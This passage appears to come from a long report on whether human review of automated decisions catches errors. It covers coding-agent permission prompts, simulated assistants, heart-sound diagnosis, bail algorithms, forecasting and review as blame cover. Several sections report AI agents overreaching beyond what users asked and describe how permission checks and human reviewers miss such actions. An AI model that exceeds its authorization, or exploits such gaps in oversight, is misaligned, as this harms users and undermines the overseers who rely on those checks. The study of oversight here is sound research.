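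Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the training will favor outputs that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk but do not measure it. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize steps in a plan already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

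### Automation bias, approval fatigue and justified trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. A pilot makes an error of omission by overlooking a problem because no warning came on. A doctor makes an error of commission by ordering a needless biopsy because the software advised it, despite contrary evidence in the patient's file.

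Approval fatigue, as the AI company Anthropic uses the term in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sets in when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with two imaginary safeguards on the same coding agent. One sends a person five actions to approve and gets a careful answer each time. The other sends hundreds, and the person approves a malicious one without reading it. Automation bias, in which a reviewer trusts the machine more than her own judgment, can affect even the first case she sees. Sending fewer requests may therefore relieve fatigue, but it won't correct this bias.

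Even diligent reviewers can neglect some checks. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Knowing about the danger did not seem to help, since developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who were not. However, the survey relied on self-reports, and the better-informed developers may have used agents more.

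Some inattention is reasonable. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an agent's commands is dangerous and reading a command properly takes 30 seconds. A developer would then spend about 83 hours reading for every dangerous command she came across. She is right to skim if the worst likely result is an afternoon spent restoring files, but not if it is the loss of a customer database. Practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said they adjusted their scrutiny in roughly this way, according to the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. But they also looked less closely when they were short of time, which has nothing to do with whether the action is safe.

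A developer who skims because their trust in an agent is justified will still stop at an odd-looking command, and will read more closely once the agent starts making mistakes. A reviewer affected by fatigue or automation bias may do neither. As long as the system works well, both approve nearly everything, so their approval rates don't distinguish them. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A tool that did so could stop asking for approval because a tired reviewer had approved everything one afternoon.

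### One dangerous command in a permission prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode an AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous, so the user sees far fewer prompts. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports an experiment that compared this check with human reviewers.

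Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

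The announcement also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a tester had reviewed everything the automated check allowed, the number of commands stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943. Testers rejected 15% of the commands the check blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so testers and the check tended to miss the same ones. Ghanem expected this kind of overlap between two AI models, but here it appears between a model and people. The 5% is based on only 116 commands.

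Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rejection rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue during the session also explains only a small part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of even the early dangerous commands. They may have already had a habit of clicking through prompts, not understood the commands, or not cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

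The study's main weakness is that the testers worked in an environment built for the experiment, and a developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read carefully. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people who choose manual approval may be working on different projects from people who choose auto mode.

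Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer prompts. In the same announcement, it reports that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. The experiment measured only catches, not wrong overrides, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The best available figure for wrong overrides comes from the company's earlier post, which reported that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own employees. In the same tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that the check missed 81.0% of overreaching actions on tasks with deliberately ambiguous authorization.

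In the experiment, the automated check was far better than testers clicking through prompts at recognizing plainly dangerous commands. This doesn't show that machines review better than people in general. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

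### Why users reject plans but approve commands

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Neither figure measures how often they catch errors. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, and a user may reject a good plan because she prefers another design. But people who reject 39% of plans are evidently reading them, so the 97% approval rate can't be explained by users who never pay attention.

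Plans are easier to review than permission prompts. A plan usually arrives before the work begins, when changing course is still easy, and it concerns the user's goal, which she understands better than the agent does. A permission prompt interrupts her in the middle of something else, often with a single line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different tools show their users and finds that plans and previews of file changes carry the most information and raw commands the least, even though raw commands make up most of the approvals that people face.

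This is an argument for having people review plans and leaving routine commands to an automatic check. But an agent may depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. A user who reads the plan can catch a misunderstanding of her goal, but not a careless deletion that the plan never mentioned.

People can also review individual actions better when they understand them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. The prompts described each action in plain words. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more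 than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The studies differ in too many ways to credit the wording alone. For example, faults were far more common in Yan's study, and the whole session took about 11 minutes.

The type of overreach also affected whether participants stopped it. Only 21% of these participants let the assistant announce publicly that the user was traveling, but 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which looks helpful even though nobody had asked for it.

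A second group in the same study set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants were no stricter with the prompts that remained. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. The comparison is rough because their own rules determined which actions they saw, but it counts against the idea that fewer prompts alone make reviewers more careful.

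### Doctors and a failing AI

Reviewers can also look carefully, reach the right answer, and then give it up. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports a randomized trial of this. The 48 participants, described in the paper as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI.

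The instructions listed the AI's accuracy as 96%, but it was right about 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, which gave participants another sign that something had broken.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers, and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so participants were right whenever they overruled it. They therefore caught 58% of its errors there, a much higher rate than the testers managed with Claude Code, but these participants were reviewing a system that had failed completely. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 reported noticing the decline without a prompt, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the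 system. In the first block, the participants' 81% accuracy was below the AI's own 90%, so they must have overruled some correct advice.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and in the last block they got 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Many researchers, including Mitchell and colleagues, recommend judging first because a reviewer who has already formed a view should be less inclined to adopt the machine's. In this study, the unaided answers of participants who judged first stayed about as accurate as before, but the participants became less confident in them and switched from right answers to the AI's wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the machine.

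The trial had 24 people in each group, too few to safely conclude that judging first does harm. It also took place in a laboratory, without real patients or their other test results, and every participant saw the AI get worse in the same order. A real malfunction might be subtler or might come and go, and it would probably be harder to notice on a busy ward. Still, the trial shows that requiring reviewers to think for themselves first does not reliably protect them from automation bias.

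### Call screeners who set aside wrong scores

The best evidence that ordinary reviewers can resist a faulty system comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to rate each case from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool labeled the investigation mandatory, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

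The county later discovered that a glitch had corrupted some of the tool's inputs, often by recording zeros where a family had a history. Many scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen.

The screeners investigated 66% of all the cases the tool labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labeled by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The visits that followed supported their choices. Social workers opened a case or provided services for more than half of the families they visited in that range whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

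The screeners did not detect the glitch. They seem to have judged each family on what they knew, which was often better than the score. They did not catch every error. They still investigated more than half of the wrongly labeled cases, and they showed no clear resistance to scores that were too high outside the top range. The study uses past decisions and measures most errors against the score the tool should have given, which could be a poor guide to a child's safety. But these were trained staff making real decisions over many months, so the result is harder to dismiss than one from a short experiment.

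### Conditions that help reviewers

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the screeners' success partly to independent information. The screeners heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family history was correct even when the tool had miscounted it. A reviewer who sees only a machine's output can judge whether it looks plausible, but she needs another source to find out that a plausible output is wrong.

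She also needs time to use it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 answers to university test questions. That left about 15 seconds per answer, too little to read one properly. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the mistakes the AI seemed prone to make. These findings describe how the work felt, and the method reviewers preferred may not catch the most errors.

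Reviewers also need authority, according to the commentary that Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes, along with time, knowledge of the system and a practical ability to intervene. Allegheny's screeners had enough authority to decline a third of the investigations labeled mandatory, though each refusal needed a supervisor's signature. Formal authority may not help much if reviewers fear being blamed for using it.

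None of this helps if the reviewer cannot see the fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The prompt does not display that code, so a developer cannot tell from the request whether it is safe to approve.

The participants in the heart-sound trial had most of these advantages. They could replay each recording without limit, they had the final say, and their first answers were better than their final ones. But they did not have an accurate idea of how well the AI was currently working. One doctor may see too few cases to notice a decline, so Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to track a system's performance across many patients. A hospital that did this could warn its doctors as soon as the advertised accuracy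 was out of date.

Experience may be the hardest condition to preserve. The Allegheny screeners had learned to assess families before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the operators who would succeed those trained in manual control. She proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or providing a simulator if that idea seemed laughable.

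## The missing comparison with no review

An organization can give its reviewers time, information and authority and still not know whether their reviews do any good. To find out, it has to compare what happened with what would have happened to the same cases without review. Few organizations make that comparison, and their ordinary records rarely allow it.

### What ordinary records leave out

A typical review log lists who looked at each output, when, and whether they approved it. To learn what difference the reviewer made, someone would also need the eventual outcome and the machine's original output, which the drug company had thrown away. The reasons for changes can be missing too. In a survey that Fildes and Goodwin describe, 69% of companies claimed to record why they had adjusted each forecast, but none of the four companies the researchers observed collected this information effectively.

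Harms that a review prevents do not appear in any record. When an engineer rejects a faulty code change, she may prevent an outage, but the log shows only a rejection followed by a week without outages. It would look the same if she had wrongly rejected a sound change. Managers can therefore mistake a useful review for a waste of money, or credit a useless one for years in which nothing would have gone wrong anyway.

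Comparing reviewed cases with unreviewed ones can mislead as well. Suppose an insurer sends its most complicated claims to staff for review and pays the rest automatically. If 6% of the reviewed claims end up with errors, compared with 2% of the others, the review looks harmful. Yet without review, 12% of the complicated claims might have contained errors, in which case the review cut errors by half. Comparing this year with the year before the review began is not much more reliable, because the software, the staff and the claims have probably all changed.

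### A person, a machine, and both

A fair comparison tests three arrangements on the same kind of case: a person deciding alone, the machine deciding alone, and a person reviewing the machine's output. Suppose doctors working alone classify 80% of scans correctly, a program alone gets 90% right, and doctors who review the program's answers get 86%. The vendor can truthfully advertise that its program makes doctors more accurate by 6 percentage points, but the doctors' review also makes the results 4 points less accurate than the program's own. A hospital deciding whether to buy the program needs the first figure, and a hospital deciding whether to keep the review needs the second. A study that tests doctors only with and without the program cannot provide the second figure, because it does not measure how accurate the program is alone.

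*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options, which is what most reviewers do. Combining the two tended to improve results when the person was better alone and to worsen them when the AI was better alone.

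The benchmark in that study is demanding, since an organization often doesn't know beforehand whether the person or the machine is better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the current generation of AI systems. Later results are mixed. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, adding a human tester to the automated check would have stopped almost no additional commands, while two studies of American courts, described below, have different findings on whether judges improve on an algorithm. An average over many experiments is a reason to doubt that a review helps by default, but an organization still has to measure whether its own review does.

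### Finding the step that adds error

Forecasting is one of the easiest places to make this comparison, because customers usually buy the same amount whatever the forecast was. Anyone who saved the forecasts can score each version against actual sales. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, says a company needs to record the statistical forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales for each product and period. For 100 products forecast weekly over a year, that is only 5,200 rows. He adds a naive forecast, which assumes that the next period's sales will equal the last period's, and treats it as the placebo that the whole process has to beat.

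The table works through an invented company whose staff override the statistical forecast by hand before a meeting settles the final number.

| Step | Average error after the step | Change in error | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 30% | – | – |
| Statistical forecast | 22% | −8 points | +26.7% |
| Manual override | 24% | +2 points | −9.1% |
| Meeting | 21% | −3 points | +12.5% |

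The manual overrides make the forecasts worse, so they are the step to drop. The meeting more than makes up for them, and the final error of 21% is the lowest in the table. A manager who saw only that result would conclude that the process works.

How much the company would gain is less certain. If the meeting removes an eighth of whatever error it receives, dropping the overrides would reduce the final error to about 19%. If the meeting mostly undoes bad overrides, the final error might stay near 21%, and the company would save only the work of making them. A clumsy override may even alert the meeting to a promotion it would otherwise have missed. The company could find out by sending the meeting untouched statistical forecasts for a random half of its products.

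Some companies have acted on such tables. At the consumer goods maker Newell Rubbermaid, the statistical forecast was 5 points more accurate than the naive one, but manual overrides lost 2 of those points. The mattress company Tempur-Pedic stopped making its salespeople adjust every forecast and instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", which led to fewer pointless changes. Gilliland worked for a forecasting software vendor and took these examples from practitioners' own accounts, so they show that the method is practical but not how much it typically saves. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) offers broader evidence from six earlier studies. Across about 147,000 forecasts, adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products.

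In *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, Doherty (2024) objects that the method measures correlation, not causation. If a marketing manager raises a forecast because of a new slogan and sales rise for an unrelated reason, the manager is still credited with adding value. Doherty argues that the method can identify only "lucky/unlucky tweaks". He works for Lokad, a vendor that favors automated forecasting, though he accepts the method as a one-time check on overconfident planners.

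The objection is right about any single forecast. But a company deciding whether to keep a step needs to know whether the step reduces error, which the saved forecasts show directly, and whether it will keep doing so. It doesn't need to know whether the slogan worked. Luck should even out over many products and months, and Gilliland warns against acting on small differences that could be chance. Doherty's complaint that the method ignores money is harder to answer, because a step that improves forecasts for cheap products and worsens them for a few expensive ones could show positive value added and still lose the company money.

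A comparison can also go wrong by scoring reviewers on something they were not trying to do. At a British retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The forecasters used "forecast" to mean their estimate of the stock needed to cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than a prediction of likely sales.

### When the decision hides the outcome

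A court has a harder problem than a retailer. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial. The main risks of release are that he will miss court or be arrested for a new crime. If the judge releases him and he disappears, everyone can see the mistake. If she detains a man who would have caused no trouble, nobody can show that she was wrong, because he had no chance to behave well.

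Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They can see outcomes only for cases decided one way. A bank has the same problem because it can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid a loan.

Selective labels make it hard to compare a judge with an algorithm even when the records are complete. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them, or 15%, miss court or face a new arrest. An algorithm would also have released 800, but 100 of these are people the judge detained. Among the 700 whom both would release, the records show 90 cases of misconduct. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from 90 to 190, depending on how many of the other 100 would have missed court or faced a new arrest. Its misconduct rate would be between 11% and 24%, so the records don't show whether it would have beaten the judge's 15%.

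### What happened when judges overrode an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this problem using data on 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges could disagree, and did in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

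The method relies on judges having worked in rotation around the clock, which made the assignment of defendants to judges nearly random within a given shift and period. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, but the strictest released just over 70% of them and the most lenient more than 95%. The behavior of people released by lenient judges gives an idea of how similar people detained by strict judges would have behaved if released.

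If a judge released everyone below a given risk score, the researchers could measure the misconduct rate for that whole group. Where no judge released quite everyone, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different cutoffs to estimate how much misconduct would have followed if the court had released everyone below each one, as an algorithm would.

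They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Otherwise, a judge could look more accurate than another just by releasing fewer people. Matching the rates means the comparison measures only whether the judge or the algorithm was better at picking whom to release.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Counting overrides would not have identified the 10% who did better than the algorithm, because they overrode about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants. They had no more experience than the other judges, but they seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health,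 drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release.

Chance alone does not explain these differences, since a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped to predict those in the second half. But the percentages are imprecise. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, and most judges had too few cases for the researchers to rank them individually with confidence. Banning overrides would probably have reduced misconduct in this court, but it would also have stopped the few judges who improved on the algorithm from doing so, and the court could not have reliably identified those judges.

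The result depends on extending those lines correctly. When Angelova and colleagues assumed as little as possible about the line beyond the most lenient judge, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they set aside the random assignment and allowed for every possible outcome among the detained, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Judges may also have had other goals, though the law there lets them consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime.

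### A trial that left every decision with the judge

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomized trial that a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, allowed. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated a risk score for every defendant but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court. Since a judge made every decision, the trial did not conflict with any rule that a human must decide.

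The table shows the first year's roughly 1,890 cases and whether the people released on a signature bond were arrested again over the next two years.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

A judge can make two mistakes here: granting a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, or demanding bail from someone who would not have been arrested again without it. The first row counts the first mistake. Researchers can't count the second directly because of selective labels, but Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that they can still measure how much its frequency changed.

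Let *g* be the share of defendants who would face no new arrest if the judge granted them a signature bond. Some of these defendants receive one and appear in the second row. The judge demanded bail unnecessarily from the rest, whose share is *g* minus the second row. Nobody knows *g*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both columns, so it cancels out when we subtract one column from the other. The second row rose by 0.7 points when the judge saw the score, so unnecessary bail fell by 0.7 points. The first mistake fell by 1.1 points, making about 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases in total, a difference small enough to be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues' fuller analysis also found no significant improvement.

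The judge agreed with the algorithm about 6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but the decisions got no more accurate. Advice has had a stronger effect elsewhere. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases, though this doesn't show that the decisions improved.

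Most of the Dane County results concern whether the algorithm's advice helped the judge. To measure what the judge's review added, researchers need to know how the algorithm would have done alone, and no group in the trial tested that. For some defendants, the algorithm recommended a signature bond but the judge demanded bail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the algorithm could have had. They could still conclude that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have demanded bail from more people who did not need it.

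This result may not contradict the study of the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies used different tests, courts and algorithms. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's recommendations as written. Counts in the 2024 version of their paper show that the algorithm was stricter than the judge, recommending bail in more than a third of cases while the judge demanded it in about a quarter. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still use the wrong threshold for recommending bail. A court with such an algorithm might do better to change the threshold than to have judges correct the recommendations case by case.

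### A trial that settled a practical question

Sweden's breast screening program has two radiologists read each mammogram, so the second reading is a review of the first. A trial that Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this routine or a new one. In the new routine, an AI system rated each mammogram. One radiologist read those with lower ratings and two read those with the highest, with the AI's marks to help them.

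The new routine caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the old one, and did not cause more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that it cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The researchers followed the women after screening to count the cancers each routine had missed. These were 12% less common under the new routine, though that difference could be due to chance.

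For most of the women, the trial replaced a human review with a machine. Radiologists could have argued for years about whether that was safe, as American doctors did about the older detection software. The trial assigned the routines at random, which avoided the main weakness of the American studies. It does not show which part of the new routine helped, because the marks and the ratings were introduced together. No group relied on the AI alone, so the value of the remaining radiologist is still unknown.

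### A measure that fits good and bad review equally well

Companies without such a trial often rely on the numbers their systems already record. The software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. By April 2026, its developers were each submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month, up from 21.2. The total number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

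The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in another set of pull requests, where reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by about half since early 2024. Yet at the software company, the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly.

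An unchanged revert rate doesn't show that the missing human reviews were unnecessary. They may have caught little, or the automated reviewers may have replaced them well. But review could also become worthless without changing the revert rate, if AI tools reduced the number of faults at the same time. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 changes used to be faulty, reviewers stopped half of them, and developers later reverted one in ten of the faults that got through. That makes 2 reverts per 1,000 changes. If AI tools then halved the number of faults and reviewers stopped catching any, 20 faults would still get through and developers would still revert 2.

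Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at the company, while changes of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. The researchers could not tell whether the fixes were for new faults or old ones. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change, but they could not link a fix to the code it repaired. They reasonably interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the results are too coarse to show whether the remaining reviews catch anything.

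### Is it wrong to withhold a review?

Skipping review for half of all cases to see what happens is sometimes unethical or illegal, such as when the law requires a person to decide or a missed fault could kill someone. But objecting on ethical grounds assumes that the review protects people, which nobody has measured. If most of a court's overrides are mistakes, continuing them harms people too. Organizations can also learn a great deal without leaving any case unreviewed. The Dane County trial did so by varying only what the judge saw.

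A staggered rollout suits a review that is about to start or end. A company with 12 offices can rarely change all of them on the same day, so it can draw lots for the order and compare the offices that have changed with those still waiting. Anything that affects every office in the same month, such as a software update, then doesn't distort the comparison. The 2007 mammography study used an unplanned staggered rollout, but its clinics had chosen when to adopt the software.

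Another option is to record shadow decisions. The reviewer's decision takes effect, and the system also saves what the machine would have done. This takes little extra work, and it works wherever the outcome becomes known regardless of the decision, as with sales or a diagnosis that later tests confirm. It does not solve the problem of selective labels, where the decision determines which outcomes can be observed, so a court would still need to rotate its judges at random. Many organizations could assign cases to reviewers at random with almost no effort, and every case would still be reviewed.

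A company can estimate how much a review misses by having experts recheck a random sample of approved outputs. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 outputs, correctly stop 60 faulty ones and approve the other 9,940. Experts then recheck 500 of the approved outputs and find 5 faulty ones. That suggests about 99 of all the approved outputs are faulty, so the review caught roughly 60 out of 159 faulty outputs, or 38%. Because the experts found only 5, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%, but even 65% is too low to support a claim that the review catches nearly everything. If the experts tend to miss the same faults as the reviewers, the real catch rate is lower. The company can also estimate how often reviewers wrongly override the system by rechecking a random sample of the outputs they changed.

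Extra checks reveal little about very rare faults. If 1 output in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none, however careless the reviewers are. A company that worries about such faults would have to plant some and see whether its reviewers stop them.

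## Review as protection from blame

An organization may want to keep a review even after measuring it and finding that it catches little. If something goes wrong, managers can point to a record that somebody checked, which helps them even if the check had no chance of preventing the harm.

### What accountability cover is

Accountability cover is the reduction in blame that a recorded review brings, whether or not the review makes harm less likely. For a given harmful outcome, a person's cover is *B*₀ − *B*₁, where *B*₀ is the blame she would receive with no review on record and *B*₁ is the blame she would receive with one. The harm must be the same in both cases because a review that prevents harm also spares people blame, but that relief is earned. Cover can be negative. If a log shows that an engineer dismissed an automatic check's warning about a fault, she receives more blame than she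 would have if nobody had checked.

Accountability means that someone has to explain a decision and can face consequences for it. A review can increase accountability, for instance by putting an official's name and reasons in a file that an applicant can challenge. Legal liability is narrower than blame, since newspapers, voters and employers punish people without going to court. A recorded review might save a manager's job without helping the company's defense in a lawsuit.

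Using a review as cover differs from scapegoating, which shifts blame onto someone who does not deserve it, although one review can do both. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an operator for the failure of an automated system over which the operator had little control. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

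One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and misleading readings made the operators think there was too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and other people had designed the control room.

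If a company has one clerk approve 2,000 automated decisions a day, her signature may shift blame from the company to her for errors she had no time to find.

### Why cover could keep a useless review going

The argument that cover explains ceremonial reviews has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When an automated decision causes harm, people blame those responsible for it.
2. They blame them less if someone reviewed the decision and recorded the review.
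3. The reduction is the same whether the review catches most faults or none.
4. Those it protects therefore have a reason to keep the review even if it catches nothing.

People can blame someone only for harm they can see, and selective labels hide many mistakes. A bank that refuses a man a loan, for example, never finds out that he would have repaid it. The argument that review protects people from blame therefore applies best where errors become public and can be traced to a decision. It applies poorly to the drug company's forecasts, where a bad number led to surplus stock and an uncomfortable meeting.

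Even if all three premises hold, a review that works protects people better than one that doesn't. Let *p* again be the share of faulty outputs and *c* the catch rate. Leaving aside blame for wrong overrides, expected blame per output is *p·B*₀ without the review and *p*·(1 − *c*)·*B*₁ with it. The review therefore reduces expected blame by:

*p*·(*B*₀ − *B*₁) + *p·c·B*₁

A recorded review can reduce expected blame in two ways. It provides cover, meaning that people are blamed less for harm that still occurs, and it prevents some harm by catching faults. Suppose the record cuts the blame for a given harm from 100 to 60. A review that catches nothing then reduces expected blame by 40%, and one that catches 15% of faults reduces it by 49%. If the record cut blame from 100 to 10, a review that catches nothing would reduce expected blame by 90%, and a perfect one would reduce it by 100%. Strong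 cover therefore leaves managers with little further reduction in blame to gain from repairing a weak review.

The argument shows that people have a reason to keep such a review, but not that they keep it for that reason. They may believe that it works, or fear that whoever abolishes it will be blamed for the next failure. Researchers have tested parts of the argument, mostly by asking people to judge doctors.

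### What mock jurors make of a second look

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment from March 2026 that comes close to directly measuring how much review protects people from blame. The researchers gave 282 people a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain although an AI had flagged the scan. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury.

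Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it. Others read that the radiologist had looked twice, once before hearing from the AI and once after. Nearly 75% of the first group said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of the second group. The extra look had caught nothing and the patient's injury was the same, but the share who found fault was about 20 percentage points lower.

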